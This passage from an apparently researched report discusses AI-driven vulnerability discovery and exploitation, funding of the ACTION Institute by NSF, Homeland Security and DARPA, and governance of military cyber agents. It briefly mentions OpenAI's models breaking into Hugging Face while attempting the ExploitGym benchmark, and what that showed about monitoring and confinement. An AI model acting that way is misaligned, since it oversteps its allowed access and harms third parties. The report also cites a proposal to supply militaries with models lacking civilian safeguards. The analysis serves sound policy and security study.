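Organizations that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic says the difference is mainly because open-source fixes usually require volunteers and coordinated disclosure. This fits Vigna and his co-authors' argument that coordination is hard to speed up with AI.

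Attackers can also use a patch to build an exploit before users install it. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had used published Firefox fixes to build exploits for six releases before users could get the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model could therefore exploit at least some important software within seven months of Mythos Preview's announcement.

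The restrictions provided extra time, which some companies used well, but it was far too short for open-source software as a whole. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws from January 2027, compared with the usual 90 days. The change would press maintainers to fix flaws faster, and would expose users sooner when maintainers can't.

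Some critics distrust Anthropic's figures altogether. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to the company's refusal to release details, since outsiders simply have to trust it. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each logged finding so that people can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but they can't use the fingerprint to judge how serious a flaw is before the details are released. According to Garrity, of the flaws that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high and maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way.

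VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts just 217 fixes in the ledger and finds that attackers have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it traces to Anthropic. The count of fixes is probably too low, because the ledger lags behind the published advisories. The small number of vulnerabilities used may mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders acted before attackers could use them.

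### Stolen passwords and a contest between agents

Many practitioners think the debate focuses on the wrong danger. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, argues that most organizations are breached through stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched known flaws, and networks that let intruders move around freely. Criminals who can buy a password have little need for a zero-day. Elze, who works at the security consultancy TrustedSec, nevertheless accepts that Mythos Preview is very good at finding flaws and that slow patching is now more dangerous.

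He also expects defenders to recover, mostly through design changes. For example, thieves used to take card numbers from the memory of shop tills, until chip cards and better encryption made the method less profitable. Much of his advice is also on the Five Eyes list. The disagreement matters more for a research funder than for a company with old software, which should take the same steps whichever view is right.

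Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) challenge the idea of an attacker advantage more directly in *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 fifteen-minute matches between two teams, each with one AI agent attacking and another defending at the same time. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4. Defenders patched at least one flaw in 54.3 percent of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3 percent, a statistically significant difference.

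The defenders' advantage disappeared under stricter definitions of success. Defenders patched a flaw while keeping the service fully available in 23.9 percent of cases, and did so while also keeping every intruder out in 15.2 percent. Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between either figure and the attackers' success rate of 28.3 percent. With only 46 teams, however, a real advantage could easily go undetected, and under the strictest definition attackers succeeded almost twice as often as defenders.

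The setup also helped the defenders. They had full administrator access to their machine, while the attackers started with only a network address, and they didn't have to get thousands of users to install a patch. Some of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool they tested and recommend. The study is a good reason not to treat an attacker advantage as proven in 2025, but it is weak evidence about the delays that worry Vigna or the much stronger models of 2026.

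| Who | Expectation | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bliss, England and Vigna (National Academies) | Attackers gain first; defenders may gain later | Near term, then an undated longer term | Investment, better incentives, continuous AI-driven defense |
| Anthropic (Carlini and colleagues) | Attackers could gain first; defenders benefit more later | Short term, then long term | Limited first release, then trusted access |
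| OpenAI | Open models match what its agents did in July 2026 | Soon | Registration for the most capable models |
| Five Eyes agencies (NSA) | Faster and more sophisticated attacks; better defense over time | "Months" | Basic security, faster patching, AI for defense |
| Congressional Research Service | Agents help both sides; no forecast of the balance | No date | Questions for Congress, including mandatory testing |
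| AISI | Current closed-model abilities may spread without the same safeguards | Recent lag of 4–7 months | Stronger basic security and AI-enhanced defense |
| Elze | Familiar attacks get faster; defenders adapt | Already under way | Patching, access controls, safer design |
| Balassone and colleagues | No proven attacker advantage | Tests from 2025 | Wider use of open-source AI defenses |

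## What public funders want from the work

The ACTION Institute's public money comes from the NSF, a civilian science agency, and the Department of Homeland Security, which helps protect civilian networks. DARPA doesn't fund the institute, but it ran the AI Cyber Challenge and paid prize money to Shellphish, the team that built ARTIPHISHELL. The NSF mainly wants new knowledge about AI, Homeland Security wants advice and better defenses, and DARPA wants working tools that people use.

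### What the NSF asked for

The institute began as a response to the National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021), a call for proposals that set out six themes for new institutes. The first theme was intelligent agents for cybersecurity, and its goal was to prepare for a future in which attackers and defenders both rely on AI. The NSF expected several skilled opponents to strike many systems at once. It wanted agents that could infer an attacker's plan from incomplete evidence, allow for their own uncertainty, and work under human supervision.

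UC Santa Barbara reproduces the award abstract, which describes hackers "backed by powerful nation-states" who threaten computer systems in finance, medicine, manufacturing and defense. The abstract lists only defensive tasks, from correcting vulnerabilities to recovering from attacks.

The call had been broader. Its suggested topics included writing patches automatically, "active defenses and strategic counterattacks", and spreading counter-narratives to misinformation. It didn't specify how far a counterattack could go. The institute seems not to have pursued counterattacks, since none of its eight thrusts is about them, although its research on deceiving attackers comes close to active defense.

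The call also helps explain why so few of the institute's papers deal with flaws in code. The NSF wanted foundational research, meaning theory and methods that don't depend on one application, and it warned that proposals mainly applying existing AI to security were unlikely to qualify. A paper on continual learning can therefore fit the award's aims even if it doesn't mention hackers. ARTIPHISHELL, a tool for fixing real programs, is closer to the work DARPA funds.

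### Award terms and the 2026 review

The award is a cooperative agreement, which gives the NSF a continuing role in oversight. Each year's funding depends on the NSF having the money and on a satisfactory review of the institute's research, education, knowledge transfer, and efforts to broaden participation.

HigherGov's *AI Institute for Agent-Based Cyber Threat Intelligence and Operation*, a record of the award, shows that the NSF had committed about $8.3 million by August 2024, roughly two years of funding for a $20 million, five-year award. A breakdown of $4.3 million of federal spending includes $1 million from the NSF's account for donations, probably from IBM, the only private funder. The award ends on May 31, 2028.

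The funders examined the work closely at the June 2026 review. A site visit team heard from the leaders of all the thrusts, met a student council, held closed sessions and presented its views to the staff, according to the ACTION Institute's *2026 ACTION Annual Review and Knowledge Expo* (2026). The next morning, the institute's leaders answered the NSF reviewers' remaining questions. J.R. Rao of IBM also gave the researchers what the institute calls "steering advice".

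The funders' representatives almost certainly noticed that some of the people they support study attacks. One of the 19 student posters presented ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's models were attempting when they broke into Hugging Face the following month. Another presented CVE-Genie, an institute highlight project that automatically reproduces known vulnerabilities. A researcher from the security company Horizon3 gave a talk called "Offensive Informs Defensive".

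The funder's views on misuse aren't public. Under the criteria in the 2021 call, reviewers judge a proposal's contribution to knowledge, its benefit to society, and its lasting effects on training and collaboration. Neither the criteria nor the award abstract addresses misuse. The site visit team could have raised the subject in its closed sessions, so this omission doesn't show approval or indifference.

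### What Homeland Security gets

At the institute's launch, Dimitri Kusnezov, then Homeland Security's under secretary for science and technology, said the institute would help the department "better assess the opportunities and risks" of AI for its missions. Fernandez also quotes him calling the project a significant investment in cybersecurity defense. He mentioned the risks of fast-changing AI in general, but didn't say whether the institute's own research might add to them.

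Assessing risks, as distinct from building defenses, gives Homeland Security a reason to follow offensive research even if the department never uses an attacking agent. Its later contacts with the institute fit this interest. The ACTION Institute's *2025 ACTION Annual Review and Knowledge Expo* (2025) set aside two hours for comments and feedback with the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The 2026 program had no such session, though the department sent representatives.

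According to the ACTION Institute, in autumn 2026 the department's science directorate invited a third institute student to speak at its monthly research meeting. One earlier speaker had studied how skilled intruders escape detection by moving slowly and quietly, and the other had used language models to work out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need to understand both subjects, but attackers could also learn from the research.

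### DARPA's case for open release

DARPA's aim was more practical from the beginning. When DARPA (2023) announced the AI Cyber Challenge, it said that critical infrastructure was especially vulnerable because defenders lacked tools that worked on a large enough scale. Much of the code at risk is open source, often written by volunteers. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in *AIxCC* (2025), the agency's podcast about the results, that better tools would help both ordinary citizens and "the men and women in uniform". ARPA-H, a government health research agency, had joined the contest because cyberattacks on hospitals can delay care.

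DARPA (2024) let teams accept prizes and enter the final only if they agreed to publish their systems afterward under an approved open-source license. Its stated reason was to make the technology available sooner to security workers and software developers. Four teams released their systems on the day DARPA announced the winners, and all seven had done so by late September 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI later took nearly the opposite approach by restricting their most capable models to vetted users. The contest systems relied on commercial language models, which narrows the difference. Someone who uses ARTIPHISHELL with such a model still has to get past the company's safeguards, and the company can end their access. But because the code is public, DARPA can't withdraw it, and users can also try it with an open-weight model.

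In early 2025, DARPA program manager Andrew Carney dismissed the idea that adversaries would benefit from the tools, according to SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*. He cited a study that had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which the most active ransomware groups had exploited four. He reasoned that attackers already have more flaws than they use, so finding more won't help them much, while defenders don't have enough ways to analyze and patch their own software. This is a different argument from saying that the benefits outweigh the danger of misuse, and it would be an inference to say that DARPA made that judgment.

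Later evidence gives this some support. By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited about the same tiny share of the published vulnerabilities traced to Anthropic. The released systems also do not write exploits.

The argument is weaker for the state-backed hackers in the NSF's abstract. A ransomware group can attack whichever company is easiest, but a spy who wants one particular network needs a flaw in the software that runs there. A tool that searches a chosen program for flaws could therefore help that spy, even if there is a surplus of flaws elsewhere. Attackers may also start using more flaws as agents make exploits cheaper. Nick Reese, a former Homeland Security official, told Cybersecurity Dive in 2026 that the same tools could give attackers an advantage if they had access to the same data.

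The case for release also depends on defenders using the systems. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who applied their systems to important software. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per vulnerability. This result is useful, but the systems' own developers did the work and could have done it without publishing their code.

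Critical infrastructure has been harder to reach. Theori, which came third in the contest, had signed agreements with fewer than five infrastructure organizations. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander blamed slow adoption and the difficulty of getting permission. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, had more success working with the US health department on medical devices, but needed an entirely new system for that work. Georgia Tech says Team Atlanta, the winner, is now working with the Linux Foundation to make such systems easier to use outside a contest. So far, defenders have used the openly released systems on their own less than DARPA hoped.

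### Rules on publishing and disclosure

American universities generally expect to publish unclassified research. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should use classification where national security requires control. US export rules have also generally exempted published research. These principles predate AI agents by decades and make little distinction between research on detecting intruders and research on breaking in.

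A 2014 federal policy required universities that receive government money to review certain experiments on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. The policy didn't cover computer security. Copying it for cyber research would be difficult because it's easy to check whether an experiment uses an organism on a short list, but almost any research on software flaws could help an attacker.

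Security researchers rely on disclosure, which means telling maintainers about a flaw before telling the public. The AI Cyber Challenge followed this practice. When a team found a real flaw in the database program SQLite during the 2024 semifinal, it was reported to the maintainers under the project's own rules, and DARPA said the 18 real flaws from the final would be handled the same way. Disclosure works well for a single flaw, which maintainers can patch, but it does little about the risk from a published tool that can find many more.

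### Governance and military use

In its cyber strategy, published in March 2026, the Trump administration promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network "defense and disruption". Kraprayoon and Ee, in *When AI runs the operations*, take this to mean that the government now sees autonomous agents as offensive tools too. If so, the government could use techniques from defensive research in its own offensive operations. The pledge doesn't direct universities to work on offense, and it doesn't change the terms of the institute's award.

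Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) argue that governance of such agents has fallen behind the technology. Their research agenda, *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, appears in the *Cyber Defense Review*. All four work at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, but they write for themselves, not the Army. They say that executive orders from the Biden and Trump administrations encouraged the use of AI without creating new policies, laws or authorities for AI in cyber operations.

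It is unclear who must answer for the decision if a military agent shuts down a server to stop an attack and a hospital turns out to depend on that server. The person who started the agent may not have known about the server. The law of armed conflict requires people to weigh military gain against harm to civilians, which is hard to do when an agent acts in seconds. It is also unclear how much civilian data an agent may collect as it moves through a network.

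Dotterrer and colleagues see a loop that keeps these questions open. Operators don't trust agents whose behavior they can't explain, so they hesitate to use them. Officials then lack the experience to write good rules. Without rules that separate legitimate from malicious use, adversaries also gain from each advance, and their progress pressures defenders to deploy agents that aren't ready.

The middle of this loop is the least convincing part, because officials can learn from tests and accidents as well as from deployment. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and it revealed a great deal about monitoring and confinement. The agenda also came out of three months of weekly expert discussions and contains no new measurements. Some of its evidence is already old. It stresses that agents struggle to sustain multi-stage attacks, citing a model that scored zero on one such benchmark,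 but the agents that reached Hugging Face had done much better, which if anything makes the lack of rules more urgent.

Dotterrer and colleagues propose a basic set of risk standards for every sector, which could start from existing guidance by NIST, the US standards agency. They also want tests on realistic networks with active defenders, and research on when an agent should hand a decision back to a person. In 2021 the NSF had asked for much the same research on human control, so the institute's research thrust on human-agent interaction already addresses part of this agenda.

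On access to models, however, the agenda reflects military needs. It proposes that AI companies supply the armed forces with versions that lack civilian safeguards, partly for offensive operations, while keeping those versions from adversaries. DARPA released the tools from its contest to everyone, reasoning that attackers had little use for them. The Army researchers assume that advances in cyber agents reach adversaries as easily as defenders, and they want the most capable agents restricted to trusted users.
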